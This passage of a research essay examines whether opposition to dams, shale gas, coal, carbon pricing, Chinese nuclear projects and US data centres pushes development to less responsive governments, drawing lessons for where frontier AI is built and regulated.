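China broke no international norm by building reactors, so nuclear power does not really test the claim about countries that flout norms. The essay's other cases are better tests. India, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their arsenals resemble American and Soviet ones of the 1940s and 1950s. Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, and the vaccines worked less well. A scientist in China edited the genes of human embryos that became children, and the authorities arrested him. The Soviet Union is a counterexample, because it signed the treaty banning biological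 weapons and went on developing them. On the whole, the claim holds for invention but is weaker for copying, and the essay acknowledges that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation.

AI Impacts lists three ways in which AI may differ from nuclear power: researchers can do more of the work remotely, a finished system is software and so is easy to send abroad, and in simple economic models powerful AI would bring very large gains to whoever adopts it. The second difference means that the main reason reactors did not move abroad does not apply to AI. To revive the Oak Ridge design, China had to work for years on a new reactor for its own use, whereas a model trained in one country can serve customers in another the same day.

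## What happened when dams, shale gas and coal met opposition?

If opposition pushes work towards governments that respond less to the public, the effect should be easier to see with dams, coal plants and shale gas than it was with reactors. Opponents of large dams and coal plants often put pressure on the lenders, and a country that loses one lender can look for another. Gas, unlike electricity, can be shipped across oceans by tanker.

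### Dams: the World Bank and China

For decades the World Bank was the most important financier of large dams. It has funded more than 600 dam projects since the 1950s, according to River Resource Hub's *World Bank Group*, a page critical of such dams. A campaign against Sardar Sarovar, a dam on the Narmada river in western India, changed the Bank's policy. People who stood to lose their land opposed the dam, and foreign groups joined them. One was the Environmental Defense Fund, which had worked with Indian campaigners for seven years when the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported on the dispute.

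The Bank pulled its funding in 1993, according to DW. Two years later it withdrew from Arun III, a $1 billion project in Nepal that local engineers opposed because they thought smaller plants would suit the country better. A timeline from River Resource Hub shows that the Bank sharply reduced its involvement in dams for many years afterwards.

Voters can influence the World Bank through the governments that own its shares. A 1989 US law barred American directors at the development banks from supporting any project with significant environmental effects unless an adequate assessment had been public for 120 days. Radomski (2025), in *Dinosaur Dams*, credits this law with leading the banks to adopt formal environmental standards. The Bank's staff also found dams more trouble than they were worth. John Briscoe, one of its senior water specialists, said that they made up "10% of the World Bank's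 portfolio but 95% of its headaches". He still thought the Bank's retreat from dams was a mistake. Briscoe (2010), in *International financing institutions and hydropower in the developing world*, complained of critics who got their own electricity, food and water from large projects and wanted to stop the poor from doing the same.

Neither dam was permanently abandoned. India kept building Sardar Sarovar, on the Narmada River, with its own money, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated it in 2017, although many of its canals were still unfinished. An Indian state-owned company later took over Arun III. India was less responsive to Sardar Sarovar's opponents than the World Bank was, but it is a democracy, and many voters in the state of Gujarat wanted the water. The Bank was also still involved on the Narmada through its private-sector arm, which indirectly financed two newer dams there,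 according to Circle of Blue's *World Bank Loan to India Leads to Water-Damaging Projects*.

The dates of China's dam loans don't fit a direct handover from the World Bank, although China is usually named as the Bank's replacement. River Resource Hub's *Banks and Dam Builders* says that Chinese institutions took over the Bank's role and set off a new boom in dam building. Radomski's data cover every dam above 100 megawatts that China's two policy banks (state banks that lend to further government aims) financed abroad between 2000 and 2023. The first loans are from 2003, ten years after the Bank left the Narmada. The number of loans peaked in 2013, and there have been none since 2021.

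Radomski also found that at least 34 of these 43 dams reuse older designs or studies, and that multilateral development banks, such as the World Bank, had paid for the studies behind 20 of them. Some of these projects clearly moved from a more cautious lender to a less cautious one. The World Bank cancelled the Jatigede dam in Indonesia in the 1980s because its reservoir would displace too many people. China later financed a version that displaced more than 10,000.

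In Ecuador, the Inter-American Development Bank was interested in helping fund the Coca Codo Sinclair plant, but it wanted about two more years of environmental data first. The government did not want to wait, and in 2010 China's export-import bank agreed to lend 85% of the cost. In February 2020, just over three years after the plant opened, a waterfall on the same river collapsed and set off erosion that now threatens the plant. This case gives some support to the argument's last claim, that development is worse where it ends up.

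Twenty of the 43 dams is 47%, but this is not a leakage rate, because an old study does not prove that opposition stopped the original dam. Low oil prices, debt and a deadly earthquake, for example, had delayed Coca Codo Sinclair before lenders turned against large dams. But Radomski probably undercounts, because many old bank records are not online. Five of the nine dams with no known older plan are in the Mekong basin, close to China, and look more like responses to new demand.

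The multilateral banks also withdrew from financing dams less completely than the story implies. The 43 Chinese-financed dams average 414 megawatts, or about 18 gigawatts in total over two decades. Ten multilateral banks helped to finance 31 gigawatts of hydropower between 2006 and 2015 alone, according to *Chinese Overseas Development Financing of Electric Power Generation* (Chen, Gallagher and Mauzerall, 2020). In December 2024 the World Bank approved money for the Rogun plant in Tajikistan, which is larger than any dam on the Chinese list. Chinese finance therefore added to the banks' lending for dams more than it replaced it.

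The World Bank's withdrawal could have affected only a minority of projects. In 1994 the Bank said it supported fewer than 8% of the dams under construction. The Carnegie Council notes that the Bank did not fund the Three Gorges dam and that China paid for most of it itself. The campaign's clearest effect was to delay particular dams, sometimes by decades.

### Shale gas: bans in France and New York

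Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases gas from shale by pumping water, sand and chemicals into the rock at high pressure. France banned it in July 2011 after protests against exploration permits in the south of the country. New York stopped issuing permits in 2008 while it studied the risks, announced a ban in December 2014 and wrote it into law in 2020. Opponents in both places worried about their water, among other things.

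The Marcellus Shale, the main gas-bearing rock in New York, continues under Pennsylvania, which allowed drilling. Pennsylvania's gas output rose more than twentyfold between 2009 and 2021. This was Pennsylvania's own gas, and drillers would have wanted most of it whatever New York did, so a simple before-and-after comparison would greatly overstate leakage. Rigs and crews could cross the state line, and some of the investment probably did, but New York's gas stayed in the ground.

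The effect of the French ban is even harder to measure. The ban stopped exploration before any company had produced shale gas commercially in France, so nobody knows how much they would have produced without it. Poland welcomed the industry at about the same time, but the large foreign companies drilled, found the results disappointing and left. If French shale is as poor, the ban prevented almost no production, so almost none could have moved abroad.

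Neither ban reduced the demand for gas directly. New York burns gas from Pennsylvania. France imported nearly all its gas before the ban and still does. When Russian pipeline deliveries collapsed in 2022, the United States became France's largest supplier of liquefied gas, much of it from fracked wells. French voters were relying partly on a kind of drilling they had kept out of their own countryside, but the wells were in another democracy, where state governments had allowed them.

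### Coal: Western lenders leave, and China follows

Concern about climate change turned some public lenders against coal. The multilateral banks cut their support for fossil fuels from 2013, and in 2015 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, limited the export credits its members could give to coal plants. *Who Funds Overseas Coal Plants?* (Ma and Gallagher, 2021) reports that public lenders in the United States and several other Western countries dropped every coal project they had been considering. Its figures for deals that closed from 2013 to 2018 show which governments were still lending across borders.

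| Home country of the public lender | Coal capacity supported abroad (gigawatts) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 16.0 | 40% |
| Japan | 15.4 | 39% |
| South Korea | 5.0 | 13% |
| All others | 3.2 | 8% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that East Asian lenders filled the gap the multilateral banks left. But Japan and South Korea are democracies, and together they supported more coal capacity than China did. Measured in money, China's share was higher, at 50%.

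Some commentators have put China's share of overseas coal finance as high as 70%. Ma and Gallagher explain that a figure like that requires counting China's state-owned commercial banks and companies along with its public lenders, then dividing the total by the world's cross-border public finance alone, which leaves out private money. Even this gives only 62%. With private money included, Chinese finance helped fund 17% of the coal capacity that opened outside China from 2013 to 2018, and 11% of what was planned or under construction. Caixin Global's *Despite Green Push at Home, Chinese Lenders Continue to Back Coal Overseas* (2019) reported a quarter, but that included projects the lenders were only looking to finance.

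Western governments had stopped lending to coal, but Western private investors had mostly stayed, and pension savers still owned much of the industry. In January 2021 American institutions held $602 billion in coal-industry shares and bonds, 58% of all the institutional investment in coal that campaigners had traced.

When private banks pledged to stop or limit lending to coal companies, the effect seems to have depended on how serious they were. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, found that coal companies whose banks had adopted exit policies could replace little of the lost finance, and that their power plants were more likely to close. The published version estimates that this avoided 0.62 gigatons of emissions, down from one gigaton in the draft. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) studied banks that promised to limit lending for mountaintop-removal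 mining, which blasts away summits to reach coal. They found no meaningful change in average lending or in mining, although banks under media pressure cut back more. The researchers suspect that banks made the promises mainly to look green.

In September 2021 President Xi Jinping told the United Nations that China would build no new coal power projects abroad. Japan and South Korea had recently promised to end their own coal finance, as WRI's *STATEMENT* (2021) noted, and the G7 countries had pressed China to do the same. China's lenders had helped coal developers get round this kind of restriction, and now China had adopted one itself.

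*Four years on* (Nesan, Qiu and Wang, 2025) tracked the 102 gigawatts of planned, permitted or under-construction coal power abroad that Chinese companies and lenders were backing at the time of the pledge. By July 2025 developers had cancelled 59.3 gigawatts, and 31.4 gigawatts were still in the pipeline. State-owned companies and banks stopped almost at once. Private Chinese companies built more, mainly "captive" plants that supply nickel smelters and other industrial sites without connecting to the public grid. Ministries had issued guidelines, but no one in Beijing was in overall charge of enforcing the pledge.

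The pledge does not explain every cancellation. Some projects had stopped making commercial sense, and a Kenyan court blocked one. Nyabiage reports in *Chinese policy banks shut out green energy* that China's policy banks made no energy loans of any kind in 2022. The end of coal lending was therefore part of a wider retreat from energy lending. Some of the demand also moved to another fuel. In Cambodia, for example, an 800-megawatt gas plant replaced a 700-megawatt coal project.

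China did not apply the rule at home, where new and revived coal projects reached a record 161.7 gigawatts in 2025, according to Japan Beyond Coal's *Boom and Bust* (2026). Xi had given up a foreign business that was already declining, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up coal would have been. The case shows that a less democratic government can adopt a restriction it had been helping others to evade, but it is weaker evidence that such a government would restrict something it considers essential to its own economy.

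### What carbon prices did to factories

None of these cases allows a proper estimate of leakage, because nobody knows what would have happened without the opposition. Research on carbon prices comes closer. It tests what economists call the pollution haven hypothesis, the idea that strict rules push dirty industries into countries with lax ones. The best-studied test is the European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005. The system requires large power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and companies can trade the permits. Smaller sites are exempt, so researchers can compare companies that have regulated sites with similar companies that don't.

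*Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) examined the emissions that 1,122 multinationals, 261 of them regulated, reported by region from 2007 to 2014. Multinationals already have plants elsewhere, so they should be the quickest to move production. If the regulated companies had moved production out of Europe, the European share of their emissions would have fallen relative to that of unregulated companies. The study found no sign of this, even among the energy-intensive firms that the European Commission considered most at risk, and could rule out a leakage rate above 14%. Regulated companies also cut emissions outside Europe.

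According to the paper, a higher carbon price raises emissions at a company's foreign plants if the company can easily make the same product there. Otherwise, its costs and prices go up, it sells less worldwide, and emissions fall at its foreign plants too. Cleaner technology developed for its European plants can also spread to its plants elsewhere.

Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, disagree. They distrust companies' own reports, so they used maps of emissions around almost 16,000 African subsidiaries of more than 1,500 multinationals. France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and Germany did not. Afterwards, emissions around French-owned sites rose about 2.4% more than around German-owned ones. European carbon prices had larger effects in African countries with weaker environmental rules. Companies facing higher carbon prices also invested less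 in Europe while their worldwide investment stayed about the same, which suggests that they moved some of it elsewhere.

The two results may both be true. A 2% rise near African sites starts from a much smaller base than Europe's emissions, so it could fit within a leakage rate of 14%. The African data run to 2019, include national carbon taxes and may pick up emissions from neighbours of the sites. Dechezleprêtre's team covers the whole world but only measures shifts within companies, so its figures would miss emissions that move when a European steelmaker loses customers to a Chinese competitor.

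Studies of trade try to measure that second kind of loss. The OECD working paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* estimates a median leakage rate of about 3% in manufacturing and an average of 14%, so leakage is small in most industries and large in a few. The rates are highest in basic metals and in small open economies. Another OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk of carbon leakage*, gives a rough estimate that trade offset 13% of the emission cuts from carbon prices in cement and steel.

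Economists' forecasts of leakage rates under the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emission targets, had ranged from below zero to 100%, depending on the model's assumptions. Measured rates have mostly been near the bottom of that range. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review, reports that studies done after trading systems began found leakage through electricity trade between American states, and through investment moving away from the European system and China's pilot schemes. The results for trade in goods and for shifts inside companies are mixed.

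The low leakage numbers don't show what a severe restriction would do, because for most of this period permits were cheap and the EU gave many of them away to the industries most likely to move. The EU is now replacing the free permits with a border charge, which makes importers of certain goods pay a carbon price similar to the one European producers pay.

The border charge took effect in 2026. Bruegel points out that it protects European producers at home but not in export markets. Germany's environment agency compared four ways of closing that gap, including rebates for exporters and subsidies for cleaner plants, and found none clearly better than the others (Umweltbundesamt, 2026). One proposal described by DevelopmentAid would keep some free permits until 2038 in the sectors the charge covers.

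### Why some industries stay put

A company that has already paid for a steelworks will keep it open as long as sales cover its running costs. A new carbon price therefore seldom closes a plant straight away. It is more likely to affect the next investment, when the company decides whether to repair the old furnace or build a new one abroad. This kind of leakage can take decades to appear, so an eight-year study will miss much of it. In one study that Dechezleprêtre's team reviews, the German companies that responded to carbon pricing by investing abroad were mainly those with less money tied up in equipment.

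Transport costs matter just as much. Cement is heavy and cheap, so hauling it far overland can cost more than the carbon price it avoids. Metals are worth more per tonne, so they are shipped further. Electricity can travel only where there are wires, so leakage shows up between American states that share a grid. Being close to customers also saves time and makes it easier to tailor products to them. Moving production within a country avoids many of these problems, and Känzig's team cites research showing that regulated Chinese manufacturers shifted production to unregulated firms in the same conglomerate.

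Models that leave out the costs of relocating make industry look very mobile. *Decarbonization without deindustrialization in future pathways for European industry* (2025) finds that production free to relocate within Europe concentrates in places with cheap renewable power, such as Spain. The model omits moving costs, workers' preference to stay and the loss of existing suppliers, and the paper presents the result as a benchmark rather than a prediction.

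Frontier AI resembles the mobile industries in that a data centre can serve customers on another continent. Chips are also so valuable for their weight that shipping costs are no obstacle to moving them.

AI companies are less tied to their existing facilities than steelmakers are. If world compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, today's machines will provide under 3% of the total in three years. Most of the capacity in use then has not yet been built, and its owners can still choose where to put it. Any leakage of investment could therefore appear within a few years, whereas in heavy industry it might take decades.

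In other respects AI looks more like the industries that stayed. A data centre cannot move once it is running. AI developers rely on specialists with homes and families, and on suppliers used to working with them. Dam builders could replace the World Bank with a Chinese lender, and coal companies sometimes found another bank, but an AI developer that loses access to the best chips has hardly anywhere else to buy them.

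How much development moves abroad also depends on the kind of restriction. Under a carbon price, a factory can keep growing if it pays. A moratorium on data centres, like New York's ban on fracking, would remove that option, so companies that wanted to expand would have to build elsewhere. The low leakage rates in the climate studies are therefore a better guide to rules that make data centres more expensive than to a ban, which would probably push a larger share of new building abroad.

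## Are less democratic governments free of public pressure over technology?

AI work pushed abroad by a restriction at home would escape public opposition only if the new host could disregard its own public. Chinese officials sometimes respond to public pressure, although most versions of the argument assume that China can disregard it. They have cancelled or postponed nuclear projects after protests, and they answer citizens more often when they fear trouble. They do this even though the Communist Party faces no competitive elections, censors the news and sometimes imprisons protest organisers.

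### What makes Chinese officials respond

Political scientists call this authoritarian responsiveness. It is hard to measure, because a government may do what people want for reasons of its own. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, avoided this problem with an experiment. They posted a request for help on the official web forums of 2,103 Chinese counties, nearly three-quarters of the total. The request appeared to come from an unemployed man whose family had failed to get *dibao*, a cash benefit for poor households.

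Each county received one of four versions at random. The first was the plain request. In the second, the writer added that neighbours had the same problem and would "figure out what we can do together" if the county did not help. In the third, the writer threatened to report the matter to higher officials, and in the fourth, the writer mentioned being a long-standing party member. The researchers checked for replies over the next 20 working days.

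| Version of the request | Counties | Any reply | Reply visible to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 519 | 32% | 21% |
| Hint of collective action | 525 | +10 points | +10 points |
| Threat to tell superiors | 531 | +8 points | +5 points (not significant) |
| Claim of party loyalty | 528 | +4 points (not significant) | +4 points (not significant) |

A vague hint of collective action made a reply about a third more likely. Threatening to tell officials' superiors worked about as well, which fits a system where officials' careers depend on those superiors. Being a loyal party member helped little, if at all.

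The experiment counted replies, and an official can reply without granting anything. Helping with a welfare claim also costs a county far less than giving up a large investment. About 58% of counties did not reply even after the hint of collective action.

The same fear of crowds explains much of the censorship. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in a 2013 study that Chinese censors left much harsh criticism of officials online but deleted posts that might lead people to gather in the street, including posts that supported the government. So officials may give in to a protest and silence it in the same week, as they did in some of the disputes over nuclear sites.

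### Nuclear projects that met protests

Chinese planners once paid little attention to such opposition. In the 1980s more than a million people in Hong Kong, then under British rule, signed petitions against the Daya Bay nuclear plant just across the border, according to Scientific American's *Public Trust Crisis Threatens China's Nuclear Ambitions*. China built it anyway. Hong Kong now takes about 80% of the plant's output, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*.

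Two Chinese state companies planned a 45 billion yuan ($7.3 billion) complex in the Heshan district of Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong province, to enrich uranium and make about two-thirds of the fuel their reactors would need. Villagers who had to give up their land heard only that it was for an "industrial park", according to the anti-nuclear group WISE. The Heshan government made the project public on 4 July 2013, and protesters marched on its offices on 12 July. The next day it cancelled the project "to respect the public opinion", according to a one-line statement quoted in DW's *No to uranium-enrichment plant* (2013).

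The fuel complex was cancelled nine days after it was announced, faster than democracies settle almost any planning dispute. But World Nuclear News' *Guangdong nuclear fuel centre 'cancelled'* reports that the central government was negotiating at the time to buy most of Guangdong province's stake in one of the two companies and move its headquarters to Beijing. That company therefore had less reason to favour a site in Guangdong. The protest very probably decided the date of the cancellation, and the takeover may have made the site easier to give up. The companies still wanted a fuel complex and went back to looking at possible sites.

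In August 2016 thousands of people in Lianyungang, a port in Jiangsu province, protested against a plant that the French company Areva (later Orano) and China National Nuclear Corporation wanted to build. The plant would have reprocessed 800 tonnes of used reactor fuel a year, separating plutonium and uranium for reuse. Riot police broke up the crowds on a Sunday, according to Sixth Tone. The following Wednesday the city suspended preliminary work on the site. The same day, the police banned unauthorised gatherings and told residents to ignore rumours, NS Energy reported.

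The city had formally conceded very little. Firstpost's *China halts nuclear project after citizens raise safety concerns* (2016), an Agence France-Presse report, quotes its promise to "temporarily suspend" the choice of a site. World Nuclear News' *Reprocessing plant siting work halted in Lianyungang* adds that the developer was already studying sites in at least five other provinces. Lianyungang later removed itself from the list of candidates, according to Dialogue Earth.

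The French plant still has no site, but the protest is unlikely to be the only reason. The two companies had been negotiating since 2007 and, according to the Arms Control Association, still had no final contract more than a decade later. The price was around $12 billion.

Reprocessing went ahead elsewhere in China. Zhang (2026), in *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant*, concludes from satellite images that a 200-tonne plant at Jinta, in the thinly populated northwestern province of Gansu, was running by mid-2025. A second plant of the same size is finished beside it, and a third is under construction. The first Jinta plant is a separate project from the French one planned for Lianyungang (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2020), and workers began preparing it in 2015, a year before the protests. The second and third plants, which would bring Jinta's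 capacity to 600 tonnes, came after the protests, but there is no direct evidence that the government built them to replace the French plant.

### The halt on inland reactors

The largest concession came after the Fukushima accident of 11 March 2011. Within five days, China's State Council, its cabinet, suspended approvals for new nuclear plants, although builders continued work on most of the reactors already under construction. The government lifted the freeze for coastal plants in October 2012, but inland plants would have to wait until at least 2015.

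By then, a planned nuclear plant at Pengze, on the Yangtze in Jiangxi province, had drawn opposition. Jiangxi would gain the jobs and taxes, but Wangjiang county, five kilometres away in neighbouring Anhui, would share the danger. Four retired Wangjiang officials petitioned the State Council to cancel the plant, citing flaws in the choice of site and the public hearings. The Wangjiang government also opposed it, according to ChinaFile. He Zuoxiu, a well-known physicist whose family came from Wangjiang, took up the cause, and newspapers covered it widely, according to Dialogue Earth's *China’s nuclear expansion threatened by public unease*.

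Deng, Mah and colleagues (2023) interviewed people involved in the dispute for *Civic activism and petition politics in energy transitions*. They call the retired officials' method "petition politics", in which local activists avoid confronting the state and ask the central government to overrule a local one. It worked because the four knew how the system operated and had contacts inside it. The researchers found that the campaign made decisions about nuclear power more inclusive, but that such local petitions were hard to turn into influence over national policy.

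Technical concerns also held back the inland plants. After Fukushima, planners worried that a plant could pollute a river or run short of cooling water in a drought. Residents feared some of the same things, so nobody can cleanly separate the residents' influence from the planners'.

Whatever its causes, the halt has lasted far longer than the government first announced. China's 2016 five-year plan called for active preparatory work on inland nuclear plants, and provincial governments wanted the investment. Yurman, citing the World Nuclear Association, counts 31 inland reactors with preliminary approval, but construction has not started on any of them. All eight reactors that the State Council approved on 31 July 2026 are in coastal provinces, according to Caixin's *Beijing Clears Eight New Reactors as China Accelerates Nuclear Buildout* (2026).

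That is a large concession. If the 31 reactors were all about the size of those first planned for inland sites, 1.25 gigawatts, they would add roughly 39 gigawatts to the 62 that China had in operation at the end of 2025. CSIS's *China's Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that China has also missed the nuclear targets in its last three five-year plans. Suitable coastal land is getting scarce.

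None of this ended the national programme. China aims to have 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2030, which would probably put it ahead of the United States. Voters in Austria and Italy made their countries give up nuclear power, which Chinese protesters have come nowhere near doing. The protesters have influenced where and when plants are built, and they have had the most success when another part of the state supported them, as Wangjiang's government did. Local governments still influence these decisions. One has held up a proposal for two small reactors in Fujian province, according to the World Nuclear Association.

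These cases probably make the government look more responsive than it is, because a protest that police stop on the first day may never reach a newspaper. Even so, they show that a Chinese developer cannot count on building wherever it likes. But if one town refused a data centre, the developer would most likely build it in another Chinese town, and China's AI development would continue.

### Does the Chinese public object to AI?

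A government that faces little opposition doesn't need to respond to it or repress it. In surveys, people in China are among the world's most enthusiastic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The figure was 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, but 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

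Public attitudes to AI do not divide along the line between democracies and autocracies. Indonesia, where AI is popular, elects its government. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, which did not include China, only 16% of South Koreans and 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% of Americans and Italians. A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025 found that 57% in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Income, recent experience of economic growth and familiarity with the technology may therefore matter more than the form of government. If AI work moved to Indonesia or India, it might be moving to places where the public wants it rather than places where the government ignores public opposition.

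The three surveys measure different things. "Products and services" probably makes people think of translation apps and shopping sites, and Pew's question is about daily life. Neither question measures whether people want developers to build much more capable systems or would accept a data centre next door. People can also like a technology and still want limits on it. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 70% of respondents worldwide thought that AI needed regulation.

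The Chinese figures need more caution than the others. Ipsos recruits online and warns that its samples in China and several other countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. These samples leave out many of the people whose jobs are least secure. Respondents may also hide their views. In a 2024 study by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, about 90% of Chinese respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. Support fell to between 50% and 70% in list experiments, in which each person says only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones.

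AI is less dangerous to discuss than the party, so the same correction would be too large. But the government has made AI a national priority, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030, so people who doubt the plan have some reason to keep quiet. Censorship can also affect sincere answers, since people who have seldom read about a technology's harms will worry about them less. The 83% is probably too high, but the error would have to be implausibly large for the true figure to be as low as the American one.

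### Jobs and robotaxis

Open discontent over AI in China has mostly been about work. In 2024 the technology company Baidu was running several hundred driverless taxis in Wuhan, charging much less than ordinary taxis. That summer a local taxi company asked the authorities to limit them because its drivers were losing income, and its appeal set off a national argument online. Wuhan, which had promoted itself as a centre for driverless cars, let the service continue, and the drivers won no concession comparable to the Jiangmen cancellation.

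Workers who lose a job to AI have had more success as individuals. In December 2025 the labour authorities in Beijing published a set of model cases to guide later decisions. In one, a company had switched to AI and dismissed an employee who collected map data by hand. The company argued that the change in technology was a major change in circumstances, which can justify ending a contract under Chinese labour law. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal illegal because adopting AI was the company's own business decision, so it could not pass the risk on to its employee.

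The ruling makes replacing people somewhat more expensive without slowing the development of AI. It resembles the welfare replies in the county experiment, since the state helps a person with a grievance before he has reason to join with others. Taxi drivers are harder for officials to deal with because there are many of them in every city, they talk to each other, and they can block a road.

Fear that AI could escape human control or help people make weapons has not led to comparable protests in China. American campaigners have at least raised these fears in bills and election campaigns. Chinese scientists who share them work mainly through official committees and international meetings, where the government can hear them without the public taking part.

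### Does less public pressure mean weaker rules?

China regulated AI services earlier than most democracies and, in some respects, more strictly. Since 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under rules from August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot or image generator with the same potential must pass a security assessment and register the service. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, pictures, audio and video have had to carry labels, some visible to users and others hidden in the file's data.

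The newest rules, which took effect in July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality, such as companion chatbots. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft required companies to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. Parents in many democracies have been asking for similar protections.

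However, much of the system controls what a model may say. Under a technical standard from 2024, developers test a model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The first group covers content that breaches "core socialist values", such as material that undermines state power or harms the country's image. Later groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of privacy. A model that passes these tests could still help someone attack a power grid.

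China's controls on catastrophic risk from AI are much weaker. An official framework revised in September 2025 discusses humans losing control of AI and people misusing it to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but it does not bind companies. The August 2023 rules also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so a developer could train a very dangerous model and use it internally without registering it under those rules.

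California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, does apply to internal use. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, send summaries of their assessments to the state and report serious incidents. These are mostly disclosure duties, and the state does not approve models before release. Still, someone worried mainly about catastrophe could reasonably think that California, where several leading developers are based, has a more relevant law than China, while someone worried about deepfakes or addictive chatbots might prefer China's.

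Chinese regulators also respond to pressure from industry. The first draft of the August 2023 rules would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, which nobody can do for text gathered from the internet. After developers and legal scholars objected, the final version required only effective steps to improve accuracy. Officials relaxed the rule because they wanted Chinese companies to catch up with OpenAI, and public pressure played little part in the decision.

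### Quick restraint and suppressed warnings

One view is that autocracies could restrain AI better than democracies if they decided to, because they don't need to win a vote or survive a lawsuit. China's five-day response to Fukushima supports this. So does its treatment of bitcoin mining, which uses warehouses full of specialised computers and a lot of electricity. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China had nearly half of the world's mining power in the spring of 2021. The government cracked down that May and June, and by July the measured share had fallen to zero.

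The machines did not all stop. Miners shipped many of them abroad, and the American share of world mining roughly doubled between April and August, to 35%. Computing equipment was moving from an autocracy to a democracy, the opposite of what the argument predicts. By January 2022 China's share was back to about a fifth, because some miners were operating in secret. The quick ban therefore failed to stop all mining in China and shifted some of it abroad, even though the country has a powerful police force.

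As with its pledge on foreign coal plants, Beijing had little to lose by acting against bitcoin, which it regarded as a financial risk and a waste of power. But it considers AI essential to its economy and army. Being able to act quickly makes no difference if a government does not want to act, and without elections the public has few ways to change the government's mind.

Others fear that an autocracy would not hear about a danger in time. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness that turned out to be Covid-19. Local officials had reason to hide bad news from their superiors as well as from the public. An engineer at a Chinese AI company who found a serious fault in a model would likewise have no free newspaper to go to and no opposition politician to hold a hearing. Threatening to tell superiors, which worked on county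 governments, would help little if the superiors wanted the project to succeed.

Democracies can ignore warnings too, and companies everywhere have reasons to keep quiet about faults, but in a democracy more people can find out. China stopped reporting its stocks of civilian plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2017, and Zhang found no official statement that the Jinta plant had opened. He worked out that it had, partly from steam rising over the chimneys in winter. Satellites can find a large data centre in much the same way, but they cannot show which model is being trained there or whether anyone has tested that model for danger.

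## What has the American backlash done to where data centres are built?

In the United States, public pressure on AI mostly concerns data centres. During 2026 the opposition spread from planning boards to governors' offices, just as developers were preparing to more than double the capacity they add each year. The country is therefore the closest thing to a live test of whether opposition moves AI development. But most of the statewide restrictions are less than six months old and a large site takes about two years to build, so the evidence is better on where companies plan to build than on where they have built.

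### What the polls found

In a Gallup survey published in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and about a quarter were in favour (Mint's *Anthropic IPO faces AI, data centre backlash* (2026)). An August survey by Heatmap, a climate news outlet, put local opposition at 75% (The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026)). Six in ten told the Pew Research Center they would not be comfortable with a new data centre nearby, and 58% said they disliked politicians who supported building them near homes (Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026)). Because the pollsters asked different questions, we can't tell from these figures whether opposition was still growing over the summer.

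People object more to a data centre near them than to data centres in general. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Americans approved of the pace of construction nationally, but only 14% would support an AI data centre in their own community, according to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition* (2026). Many people would apparently accept a project elsewhere, which favours moving it over cancelling it.

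Campaign advertising is better evidence of change than the polls. By August, candidates from both parties had spent more than $35 million on advertisements against data centres. Nearly 8% of campaign video advertisements mentioned data centres, up from 1% a year earlier, according to CNN figures in Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*.

It is less clear how many votes the issue decided. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but the question did not make them choose between issues. When a Marquette poll in Wisconsin compared issues, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Concerns about data centres and the cost of living overlap,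 because many opponents blame data centres for their electricity bills.

### What the states and towns did

New York enacted the first statewide moratorium in July. In Texas, the largest market, the grid operator ERCOT stopped approving new large connections in August. The next month Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had courted the industry, told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. Oregon had already closed state land to them, and in October it also froze their air and water-discharge permits until July 2027.

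Despite the pause, Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a broader moratorium. Democrats also took the governorships of Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada from Republicans. The Texas regulator resumed its reviews on 17 November at Abbott's request, but ERCOT's pause continues. Hinojosa has pledged a new permit pause from 19 January until the legislature passes protections for residents.

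"Moratorium" covers quite different policies. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, supports a "conditional" one that would require companies to pay all their utility costs and employ only union labour, according to UA.News' *US voters back data center restrictions in 40 votes*. A rich developer could meet those terms and keep building, but a pause like Hinojosa's would stop it at least until the legislature acts.

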